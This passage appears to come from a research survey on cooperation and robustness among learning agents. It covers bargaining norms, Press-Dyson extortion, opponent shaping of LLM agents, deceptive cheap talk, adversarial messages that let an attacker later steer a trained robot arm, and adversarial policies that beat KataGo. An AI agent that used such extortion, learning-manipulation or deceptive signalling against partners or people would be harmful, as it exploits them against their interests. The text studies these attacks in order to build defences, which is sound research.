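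A pair's score is 0 if cooperation fails and 1 if its play is optimal under at least one of the welfare functions in the experiment. In the two games with a single cooperative outcome, agents from different runs cooperated well. In the bargaining games, scores fell slightly when the agents had trained on the same welfare function and sharply when they had trained on different ones.

LOLA receives no explicit welfare function, but in the repeated matrix game its separate runs settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate in cross-play. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all LOLA runs ended up close to the egalitarian outcome, so agents from different runs had little to disagree about and cross-play caused little additional loss.

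Tit-for-tat agents failed differently in the two games. In the repeated payoff-table game, they did not treat the partner's choice of the other concert as defection, but they had no way to respond to it. In the bargaining Coin Game, they mistook the partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which can follow more than one norm. A norm here is a rule for how to cooperate, with a test for violations and a punishment for them. The agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one. If its partner seems to be following a different function, the agent draws again from the set. It punishes only if no function in the set explains the partner's behaviour.

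These are the scores for tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining Coin Game. Rows show what the first player accepts, and columns show what the second accepts.

| | Utilitarian only | Inequality-averse only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the repeated table game, norm-adaptive agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. In the bargaining Coin Game, the result also depended on which agent held which norm. Two agents with no welfare function in common scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when their norms were swapped. In the pairing that scored 0.92, each player was probably following the norm that favoured its partner, so one player was willing to let the other take disagreement coins, but the other never tried to take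 them. This suggests that different norms harm cooperation most when each player follows the norm that favours itself.

The results show that this kind of failure can happen, but give little indication of how often it would. The researchers wrote the welfare functions by hand, discarded utilitarian runs that had learned the egalitarian outcome in the table game, and assumed that each agent knows the other's rewards.

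Some evidence also suggests that agents with different training can bargain better than copies of the same agent. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied pairs of language models negotiating over tasks with varying degrees of conflict. When conflict was high, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini achieved 79.8% joint efficiency together, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each played with a copy of itself. These models could talk, and nobody had trained them to follow opposing norms. Separate training alone is therefore not enough to produce the failures that Stastny and colleagues found.

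### The price of flexibility

A norm-adaptive agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts either welfare function and its partner accepts only one, they use the one the partner accepts. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation.

The asymmetric table shows how it works. Suppose each designer chooses between a flexible agent, which accepts either concert, and a stubborn one, which accepts only its own favourite. Two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time. Ignoring the rounds they lose while settling, the average payoffs are:

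| | Partner flexible | Partner stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The designers still have a bargaining problem, but it is now over whose agent will be flexible. If the partner is stubborn with probability $s$, a flexible agent earns $3-s$ on average and a stubborn one earns $4(1-s)$, so flexibility is better when $s$ is above 1/3.

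When both agents are stubborn, they get nothing. The agent could have guaranteed itself an average of 4/3, whatever its partner did, by choosing Bach with probability 1/3. This part of the loss comes from how the designers trained the agent.

The formal version of the argument considers two welfare functions, $w$ and $w'$, with equilibrium pairs $\pi^w$ and $\pi^{w'}$. The agent plays its half of the first pair and the partner plays its half of the second. Stastny and colleagues state that, for each player $i$,

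$$J^i(\pi^w_1,\pi^{w'}_2)\le\min\{J^i(\pi^w),\,J^i(\pi^{w'})\}$$

Neither player does better than it would under the norm it likes less. A policy that beats this bound cannot be part of an equilibrium, so it is exploitable.

The stated inequality does not hold in every game. Because $\pi^{w'}$ is an equilibrium, the agent cannot gain by deviating from it alone, so $J^1(\pi^w_1,\pi^{w'}_2)\le J^1(\pi^{w'})$. Likewise, the partner gets at most $J^2(\pi^w)$. The equilibrium conditions imply only these two limits. If each player follows the norm it prefers, the limits equal the stated bound, which in the asymmetric table is 2 for the agent and 1 for the partner.

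If each player follows the norm that favours the other, the bound can fail. This happens if we change one cell of the table so that the players get 2.5 and 1.25, instead of nothing, when the agent chooses Stravinsky and the partner chooses Bach. Both concerts are still equilibria, and the three welfare functions still lead to the same choices. The mismatch is still inefficient, since a shared coin toss would give the players 3 and 1.5. But two players who each defer to the other now get 2.5 and 1.25, more than the 2 and 1 that the inequality allows.

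The incentive to be stubborn can also disappear. In *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024), agents choose a welfare function to maximise, assuming that the partner will respond in its own best interest. An agent may choose its own reward or the egalitarian function. In the game Tandem, two selfish agents get −30 each, and two egalitarian agents get 0. In a mixed pair, the selfish agent gets −6.24 and the egalitarian one −11.24. The egalitarian choice is therefore better for the agent whatever its partner chooses, and a partner that insists on being selfish lowers its own payoff as well as the agent's.

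In Chicken, the best choice depends on the partner, so Levi and colleagues let agents learn it by trial and error. Their agents learned to be selfish with a simple learner that gives way, and to prefer egalitarian or fair outcomes with copies of themselves. Learning this took many episodes with the same kind of partner, and an agent meeting a stranger does not have those episodes.

### Compromises that do not reward stubbornness

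An agent can accept less than it considers fair without giving its partner a reason to demand more. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests accepting an unfair deal only if the partner does worse than it would under the agent's own idea of a fair deal. Suppose the agent thinks (12, 12) is fair, the partner thinks (11, 13) is fair, and they get (8, 8) if they don't agree. The agent should refuse (11, 13), because accepting it would reward the partner for its skewed idea of fairness. It can accept (10, 11), which gives the partner less than the 12 the agent considers fair.

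A commenter on the post proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets the payoff the other considers fair for it. That gives (11, 12) in this example. Another commenter objected that under this rule a player's payoff doesn't depend on how much it concedes, so it has no reason to be generous. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making the partner lose a little more with each step away from the agent's fair deal.

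In the asymmetric table, the commenter's rule gives the agent 2 and the partner 1, which equals the bound for two players who each hold their preferred norm. They could average these payoffs by going to each concert a third of the time and deliberately missing each other the rest of the time. The shared coin toss is better for both, but an agent willing to accept it risks conceding to a partner that will accept only something better for itself.

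*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) derives a guarantee at the same level. The players are programs that can read each other's code. If their default plans clash, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs play an efficient outcome from the overlap.

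The paper shows that players have no reason to settle for less than a minimum, the worst payoff each could get in any efficient outcome. In the asymmetric table, these payoffs are again 2 and 1. An agent can safely add outcomes that reach this minimum, because this does not offer its partner a better deal at its own expense. The proof assumes that players are certain their partners will not punish them for the addition. It also requires programs that can inspect each other, so it does not apply directly to strangers whose policies are hidden.

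### Training with partners that have hidden rewards

A more practical approach is to give the training partners interests of their own. In Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, each training partner has a reward function that only it can see. The method has three steps:

1. Draw random weights for events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. Each set of weights defines one hidden reward.
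2. For each hidden reward, train a partner to maximise it alongside an agent that maximises the ordinary task reward. Keep the partners that behave most differently from one another, and add others trained on the task reward alone.
3. Train the final agent with partners drawn from this pool, again to maximise the task reward.

Yu and colleagues tested Hidden-Utility Self-Play in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In one kitchen, soups need either three onions or three tomatoes, and the tomatoes are far away. Earlier methods filled their training pools with partners that made only onion soup. When agents trained this way met a partner that insisted on tomatoes, they added onions to the same pot and ruined the soup. With a scripted partner that preferred tomatoes, three earlier methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3, while Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 277.9. In games with people, its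 agent was the only one that correctly added tomatoes to a pot already partly filled with them, and it did about as well as the others when people preferred onions.

*CooT* (2025) uses the same kind of game, with rewards that only the partner can see, to train a transformer that adapts to its partner from the record of their play.

In both set-ups, the agent learns to accommodate partners whose preferences differ from the task reward, but has no competing preference of its own. The partners that Yu and colleagues train also have fixed policies, so they do not become more demanding when the agent gives way. If we trained an agent in the same way on the asymmetric table, with some partners that always chose Bach and others that always chose Stravinsky, its best policy would be to work out which kind it had met and choose the same concert. It would avoid the mismatch, but any partner could get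 its favourite concert by always choosing it.

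## Manipulative partners: how adaptation can be exploited

A manipulative partner deliberately chooses its behaviour to influence what the agent learns, whereas a partner that always chooses its favourite concert benefits from a flexible agent without planning to. The standard example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. In each round, as in the table near the start, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

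### Extortion

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can impose an unequal split of the gains from cooperation. This player, the extortioner, only has to remember the previous round. Its policy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
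|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against this policy, the extortioner's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the partner's gain, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, but there is a shorter argument. Let $v_1,\dots,v_4$ be the long-run shares of rounds with each outcome, in the order of the table, and let $p_1,\dots,p_4$ be the four probabilities. The extortioner cooperates in a share $v_1+v_2$ of rounds. Shifting the count by one round makes no difference in a long game, so this share also equals $p_1v_1+p_2v_2+p_3v_3+p_4v_4$. Subtracting one from the other gives

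$$(p_1-1)v_1+(p_2-1)v_2+p_3v_3+p_4v_4=0$$

The extortioner controls all four coefficients. It wants its own payoff minus 1, less three times the partner's payoff minus 1, to average zero. That quantity is $-4$ when both cooperate, because $(3-1)-3(3-1)=-4$, and it is $-13$, $7$ and $0$ for the other outcomes. The extortioner therefore makes the coefficients proportional to these numbers. Any multiplier up to 1/13 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson took half of that, 1/26, which gives $p_1=1-4/26=11/13$, $p_2=1-13/26=1/2$, $p_3=7/26$ and $p_4=0$. With $s_X$ for the extortioner's average score and $s_Y$ for the partner's, the equation now reads

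$$s_X-1=3(s_Y-1)$$

The partner does best by always cooperating. Mutual cooperation then occurs in a share $x$ of rounds, where $x=\tfrac{11}{13}x+\tfrac{7}{26}(1-x)$, so $x=7/11$. In the remaining 4/11 of rounds, the extortioner defects while the partner cooperates. The extortioner averages $3\times\tfrac{7}{11}+5\times\tfrac{4}{11}=\tfrac{41}{11}$, or about 3.73, and the partner averages $\tfrac{21}{11}$, or about 1.91. If both always cooperated, each would average 3.

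The extortioner can choose a factor other than 3. As the factor grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 13/3 and the partner's approaches 1. The partner can get 1 by always defecting, so a very large factor leaves it little reason to cooperate. A factor of 1 gives a fair strategy, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

Press and Dyson proved that a partner does no better against an extortioner by remembering more rounds or by changing its policy from one round to the next. They also simulated partners that kept making small changes to their strategy to raise their own score. With an extortion factor of 5, every simulated partner ended up scoring 1.59, while the extortioner scored its maximum of 3.94.

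The adaptive partner responds correctly to the policy it faces. If the extortioner will never change, 1.91 is the most the partner can get, and this is more than its security value of 1. Its error, if it makes one, is to assume that the extortioner will never change. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with less. Refusing makes sense only if the proposer might come back with a better offer.

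People seem to refuse to give in to extortion, at least sometimes. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people cooperated half as often with extortioners as with generous players, which made generosity more profitable. The paper itself reports that extortion was more profitable, and suggests that people in the earlier experiment may not have had enough time to learn. If so, people become extortable by learning to do better for themselves.

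### Opponent shaping

Press and Dyson worked out their strategy by hand for a game with two actions. Opponent shaping is the general version, in which an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on how the other player learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, the algorithm that the bargaining experiments used. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters $\theta^1$ to raise its return $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ as if the partner's parameters $\theta^2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent raises

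$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

which is its return after the partner has taken one learning step of size $\eta$ towards a higher return of its own. The direction of that step depends on $\theta^1$, so the agent can influence what its partner learns. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, whereas pairs of LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat. A LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner earned more than the learner did.

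LOLA predicts only one step ahead and requires information about how its partner learns. Later methods avoid both restrictions by treating the partner's whole learning process as part of the environment. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this approach to language models. They trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on 20-round prisoner's dilemma games. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its policy after every game, while the other, the shaper, updated only after every five games. The shaper's training therefore rewarded it for how its moves changed the learner during those five games.

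Two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and earned 1 each per round. When a learner was paired with a shaper, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner earned 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained.

This is worse for the learner than Press and Dyson's arrangement, which left the partner with more than it could have secured alone. The learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so its loss comes entirely from how it learned. In matching pennies, the learner averaged −0.99, when tossing a fair coin would have guaranteed an average of 0. The games had two actions and one-word moves, and Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one model, so the numbers may not hold for larger models that can talk.

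The same technique can also help both players. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can hunt a hare alone for a smaller, safe reward. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, because most settled on hares. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

### How a learner with no regrets can still lose

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a partner can steer many learners that have the usual theoretical guarantee, no regret. This guarantee means that, over a long game, the learner does about as well as the best single action would have done against the same moves by its partner. In this version of their example, the agent has three actions, the partner has two, and the agent's payoff is listed first.

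| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| **Agent plays C** | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The partner wants to play Y while the agent plays C, but the agent's best response to Y is B. Suppose the agent always picks the action that would have earned the most in total so far, which is roughly how many standard algorithms behave. The partner plays X for the first 500 rounds, after which A's total is 50, B's is −500 and C's is 0. When it then plays Y for the remaining 500, A's total falls to 0 within 50 rounds and the agent switches to C. B would now earn the agent 1 per round, but B's total is still −450 and reaches C's only as the game ends. In each of those last 450 rounds, the agent earns nothing and the partner earns 2.

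The partner averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. Its Stackelberg value, the most it could average by committing to an announced mixture of X and Y before the agent responds, is 0.

Yet the agent has no regret in the usual sense, because no single action played throughout would have earned more than its total of 0. Swap regret is a stricter measure of how much the agent would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it used it. Replacing C with B would have gained it 450. Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a partner can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proved that this condition is also necessary, since any learner that doesn't meet it loses out in some game.

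*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) notes that this protection can take effect very slowly, and that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the protection against extortion also rules out sustained cooperation. Both measures of regret hold the partner's moves fixed, and against any fixed moves, defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating. A learner that drives either kind of regret over single moves to zero therefore ends up defecting almost always.

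### Agents that adapt within an episode

The learners discussed so far changed their parameters as they played. An agent with fixed parameters can also adapt by inferring its partner's policy from earlier rounds and responding to it. Much of ad hoc teamwork requires this kind of adaptation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied how it arises and how partners use it in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*.

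The agents were small sequence models, networks that choose each move from the full history of the episode. Each episode was an iterated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players earned 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the cooperator −1. A learning agent played half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy, without being told which kind of partner it had. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

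Weis and colleagues trained agents with either A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or Predictive Policy Improvement, in which the model learns to predict the course of play and favours the moves that do best in its own simulated continuations. Under both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The researchers then rebuilt the process in stages to find out why.

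1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out what its partner was doing and to switch to a best response within the episode.
2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by acting so that the frozen agent would respond with more cooperation than it got back.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each one's attempts at extortion pushed the other towards cooperation, at first within episodes and then in what training made permanent.

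In the second stage, the A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 per round. A player can average more than 1 only by defecting on a cooperator, and to average 1.25 it must do so in at least a quarter of rounds, so the frozen agent averaged at most 0.5. The extortioner trained by the other method earned about 0.9, which was more than its victim got but less than the 1 that both would have earned from steady cooperation. The third stage was also less reliable with A2C, as some runs moved towards cooperation and later collapsed into defection.

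The agents ended in mutual defection instead of cooperation when the researchers made either of two changes to the original training. In one, they told each agent which fixed strategy it was playing against, or that it was playing against another learner. In the other, they dropped the fixed strategies and trained the agents only with each other. Neither set-up gave the agents a reason to infer a partner's policy from its play, and extortion works only against an agent that adapts to its partner.

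Extortability helped here only because both agents were still learning. Each agent's training could respond to the other's demands, and the demands cancelled out. An agent with frozen parameters still adapts within each episode, but it cannot learn over many episodes that its way of adapting lowers its payoff, so it loses, as the frozen agent did in the second stage.

The frozen agent had only faced fixed strategies, so the result doesn't show how well the cooperative agents from the full training would resist a new extortioner. The extortioner also needed many practice episodes against the same frozen agent. A stranger wouldn't have had that practice before a first meeting, but anyone who can get a copy of a widely used agent can practice against it as much as they like.

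### Deceptive signals

A partner can also steer an agent through its messages. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this for cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and commit nobody to anything. Suppose the partner sees a number $t$, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and sends a message. The agent then picks a number. The agent wants to pick $t$, the partner wants it to pick $t+b$, and each loses the square of the distance between the agent's pick and its own target.

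If $b=0$, the partner can report $t$ and the agent can believe it. If $b$ is positive and the agent believes every report, the partner exaggerates. Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the partner says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at $a$. The agent responds with the middle of the range it has heard, either $a/2$ or $(1+a)/2$. A partner that sees exactly $t=a$ must be indifferent between the two messages, so its target has to lie halfway between the agent's two responses:

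$$a+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2}+\frac{1+a}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\frac{1}{2}-2b$$

The dividing line has to be above 0, so even this two-word language works only if $b<1/4$, and a three-word language works only if $b<1/12$. Once $b$ reaches 1/4, the agent should ignore the partner. Messages therefore become less useful gradually as interests diverge, but an agent trained only with partners who share its reward has learned to read them as if $b$ were 0.

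In Hanabi, the rules forbid false hints, but a partner can still mislead by giving a true hint that means something else by convention. The agent described earlier took a hint of the fifth colour to mean "play your second card". A partner that knows this can truthfully give the hint whenever the second card is unplayable. After three such hints, the team has lost its three lives and its whole score. The grounded beliefs of off-belief learning would block this trick. This protection matters most in games where the partner can do damage only through the agent, which is not the case in Hanabi.

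Crawford and Sobel's agent can ignore a useless message, but a neural network may not be able to. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues let an adversary add extra numbers to a learning agent's observations. The numbers depended only on the current state, and they didn't hide any of the original observation or affect the rewards or how the environment responded. The adversary couldn't see the agent's actions or parameters.

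The adversary learned by practising on complete training runs of other agents, more than eight million of them for the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart. Agents that learned in its presence did much worse than agents that received random or blank messages, probably because what their networks learned from the early part of an episode interfered with what they learned from the end. An adversary with the opposite aim made agents learn faster.

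An adversary could also influence an agent's training to gain control of the agent later. In one task, an agent learned to move a robot arm to a target while the adversary sent messages. After training, the adversary used new messages to make the arm reach for a different target. It did this almost as well as a controller that moved the arm directly, even though the adversary had never practised on that agent.

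Lu and colleagues proved that none of this can happen to a tabular learner, which stores a separate entry for every situation, if it starts out treating all messages alike. All the harm therefore comes from how neural networks generalise between situations. The agent could have earned its full return by ignoring the messages.

Suggested defenses include removing inputs that outsiders can control and watching for unusual inputs after training. Removing the channel also blocks messages from honest partners, and in this experiment an ally on the same channel made learning faster.

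### Refusal, punishment and commitment

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish extortion, most obviously by playing tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat makes the two players' long-run scores equal, while the extortioner's strategy makes its own gain over 1 three times the agent's. Both can be true only if each player averages exactly 1 per round, so they end up defecting forever. The agent then scores 0.91 less per round than if it had given in, and the extortioner scores 2.73 less.

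Suppose the extortioner responds to refusal by switching to honest cooperation with probability $r$, and otherwise never changes. If we ignore the rounds it takes to find out whether it will switch, refusal earns $1+2r$ on average and giving in earns 21/11. Refusal is therefore better if $r$ exceeds 5/11, or about 0.45, and always worse if the extortioner cannot change.

The agent can also refuse only part of the time, which reduces its payoff less and follows the same principle as Yudkowsky's rule for unfair deals. It cooperates just often enough for the extortioner to average 2.9, slightly less than the 3 available from honest cooperation. The agent then averages 1.63, so refusal lowers its payoff by only 0.28 per round and is worthwhile if $r$ exceeds about 0.2. However, the extortioner gains only 0.1 by reforming, so it may be slower to do so. *Outlearning extortioners* argues more broadly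 that such "unbending" strategies can bring about fairness and cooperation.

Punishment works better in some conditions than in others. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) found that tit-for-tat is an efficient defence against extortion when the players move in turn. Punishment is weaker against a partner that cares about coming out ahead, as *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports. It can also be misdirected, as in the bargaining Coin Game, where agents punished partners who merely had a different idea of fairness.

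The remaining defence is to commit to a policy in advance instead of adapting. A partner that learns will then adapt to the agent, and if the agent's policy is tit-for-tat, the partner does best by cooperating. But the designer has to choose the policy before knowing what the partner wants. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) studies a compromise in which the designer commits to a learning algorithm that suits a range of possible partners.

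An agent that commits to a fixed strategy also cannot adjust to a well-meaning partner with unfamiliar habits, which was the purpose of adaptation. Commitment also brings back the trade-off from bargaining, where stubbornness helps only if the other side is flexible. If two players both commit to extortion with a factor of 3, each demands three times the other's gain. Both demands can be met only if neither player gains anything, so each scores 1, the same as if they had never cooperated.

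## Adversarial policies: partners trained to make an agent fail

Committing to a fixed policy stops a partner from steering what the agent learns, but it also lets a hostile partner train against a policy that never changes. An attacker trains an adversarial policy against a fixed agent, the victim, to make it fail. The attacker can only act in the shared environment, as any other player could. It cannot modify the victim's parameters, edit its inputs or change the rules.

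### A two-player game with one learner

When two agents learn together, the best policy for each keeps changing as the other learns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, pointed out that this difficulty disappears once the victim stops learning. Let $\pi^1$ be the victim's frozen policy, and let $T(s'\mid s,a^1,a^2)$ be the probability that the two actions move the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. The attacker can average over what the victim will do:

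$$T_2(s'\mid s,a^2)=\sum_{a^1}\pi^1(a^1\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a^1,a^2)$$

$$R_2(s,a^2)=\sum_{a^1}\pi^1(a^1\mid s)\,R^2(s,a^1,a^2)$$

Here $R^2$ is the attacker's reward in the original game. The victim's action appears only inside the sums, so the attacker faces a single-agent problem in an environment with fixed rules. If the victim remembers earlier moves, the state must include its memory. Standard reinforcement learning can solve this problem by trial and error, even when $\pi^1$ is unknown. Gleave and colleagues gave their attackers unlimited practice against the victim but no access to its parameters.

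It is realistic to assume the victim is frozen, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

A successful attack also measures the victim's weakness. In a zero-sum game, exploitability is the gap between the security value and what the victim earns against the best possible attacker. Nobody can compute that gap exactly in a large game, but any attacker that beats the victim gives a lower bound on it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this test to an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attacker needed only a small network because its opponent never changed. Its winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against more advanced versions of the AI. A low figure is weaker evidence than a high one, since a better attacker might still exist.

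### Losing to an opponent on the floor

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated robots that other researchers had taught to play simple sports against each other. The robots had learned by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the lower figure. They received a reward only at the end of each game, based on whether they had won.

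In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It never stood up, but crumpled to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers also tested the runner against a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move, to check whether it had failed only because it had never met an opponent on the floor. Each blocker won less than 1% of games, so the runner coped well with strange opponents unless they had been trained to defeat it. The control was less clear in a penalty shoot-out, where even random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games against some kickers.

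The researchers then blinded the runner, by fixing its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. These are the blocker's win rates:

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blind to the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **Adversarial blocker** | 86% | 1% |

Seeing the blocker helps the runner against a normal opponent but makes it do much worse against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker therefore wins by influencing what the runner sees rather than by physically blocking it. An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, so the fault lies in how the runner's network handles unfamiliar input.

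Results in sumo wrestling were more mixed. A wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the attacker, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. Attacks were much less successful still when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, whose positions take fewer numbers to describe. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of its input.

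One defence is to train the runner further against a mixture of normal and adversarial blockers. This cut the adversarial blocker's win rate from almost nine games in ten to about one in ten, but raised the normal blocker's by nine percentage points. The extra training is therefore worthwhile if at least one opponent in ten is this particular adversarial blocker. However, a new adversarial blocker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, by lying down where the runner would trip over it. The change of tactics is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the runner had become harder to confuse, so the blocker had to interfere physically instead.

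### Go programs that beat champions and lose to nonsense

These robots were not especially good at their sports, so better training might have removed the weakness. Go is a harder test of that idea, because the best programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. KataGo learned by self-play and searches ahead before each move. The number of visits, roughly how many positions it examines per move, measures how much it searches.

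The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early and so ending the game while behind on points. After KataGo was given a hand-written rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a different attacker against the patched program. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The cyclic attack won 97% of games against an unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level well beyond the best humans. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

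KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of a lost game, often until one move before the capture.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Its wins therefore expose a particular flaw in KataGo rather than greater skill at Go. The loss is avoidable, since even a human novice can avoid it. The weakness is also not limited to one program. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, normally a hopeless disadvantage.

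KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost all 50 test games against a version using only 32 visits. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence after it had run for longer, along with two others. The first alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training the program against each new attacker in turn. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers then trained new attackers against each program.

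| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from known attacks (December 2023) | 91% | 512 |
| Positions from known attacks (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% came from a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The other three attacks were variants of the cyclic attack. A human would hardly notice the differences between them, but what the programs had learned about one variant did not transfer reliably to the next. Changing the network made so little difference that Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. An agent that trains only against itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides evaluate as settled.

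The defences did make attacks harder. A different attacker against the December 2023 program won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The attacker that won 81% against the program with nine rounds of training won only 4% when that program used 4,096 visits, though another attacker won 42% even at 65,536. Learning to resist any one known attack took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore see some hope in finding attacks faster, so that a program can train against many more of them.

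They also suggest training against a growing population of opponents instead of a single copy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods. The resulting agents were harder to exploit, but a newly trained attacker still won more than half its games against every one. In language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) found that training attackers and defenders together made the defenders more robust in tests they had not trained on, but the attackers tended to settle on a few strategies.

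The Go weakness apparently persists. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that "playing dumb" beats even the strongest programs. He described chaotic moves that the program passively follows until it collapses. This fits the earlier findings, although his remark is weaker evidence than a controlled test. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a better-publicised but different kind of victory a month earlier, beating KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and won the second game by protecting that lead with careful conventional play, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

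### What carries over to games with a shared reward

Gleave and colleagues deliberately kept to zero-sum games. In a collaborative game such as driving, they noted, even an optimal policy may be exploitable.

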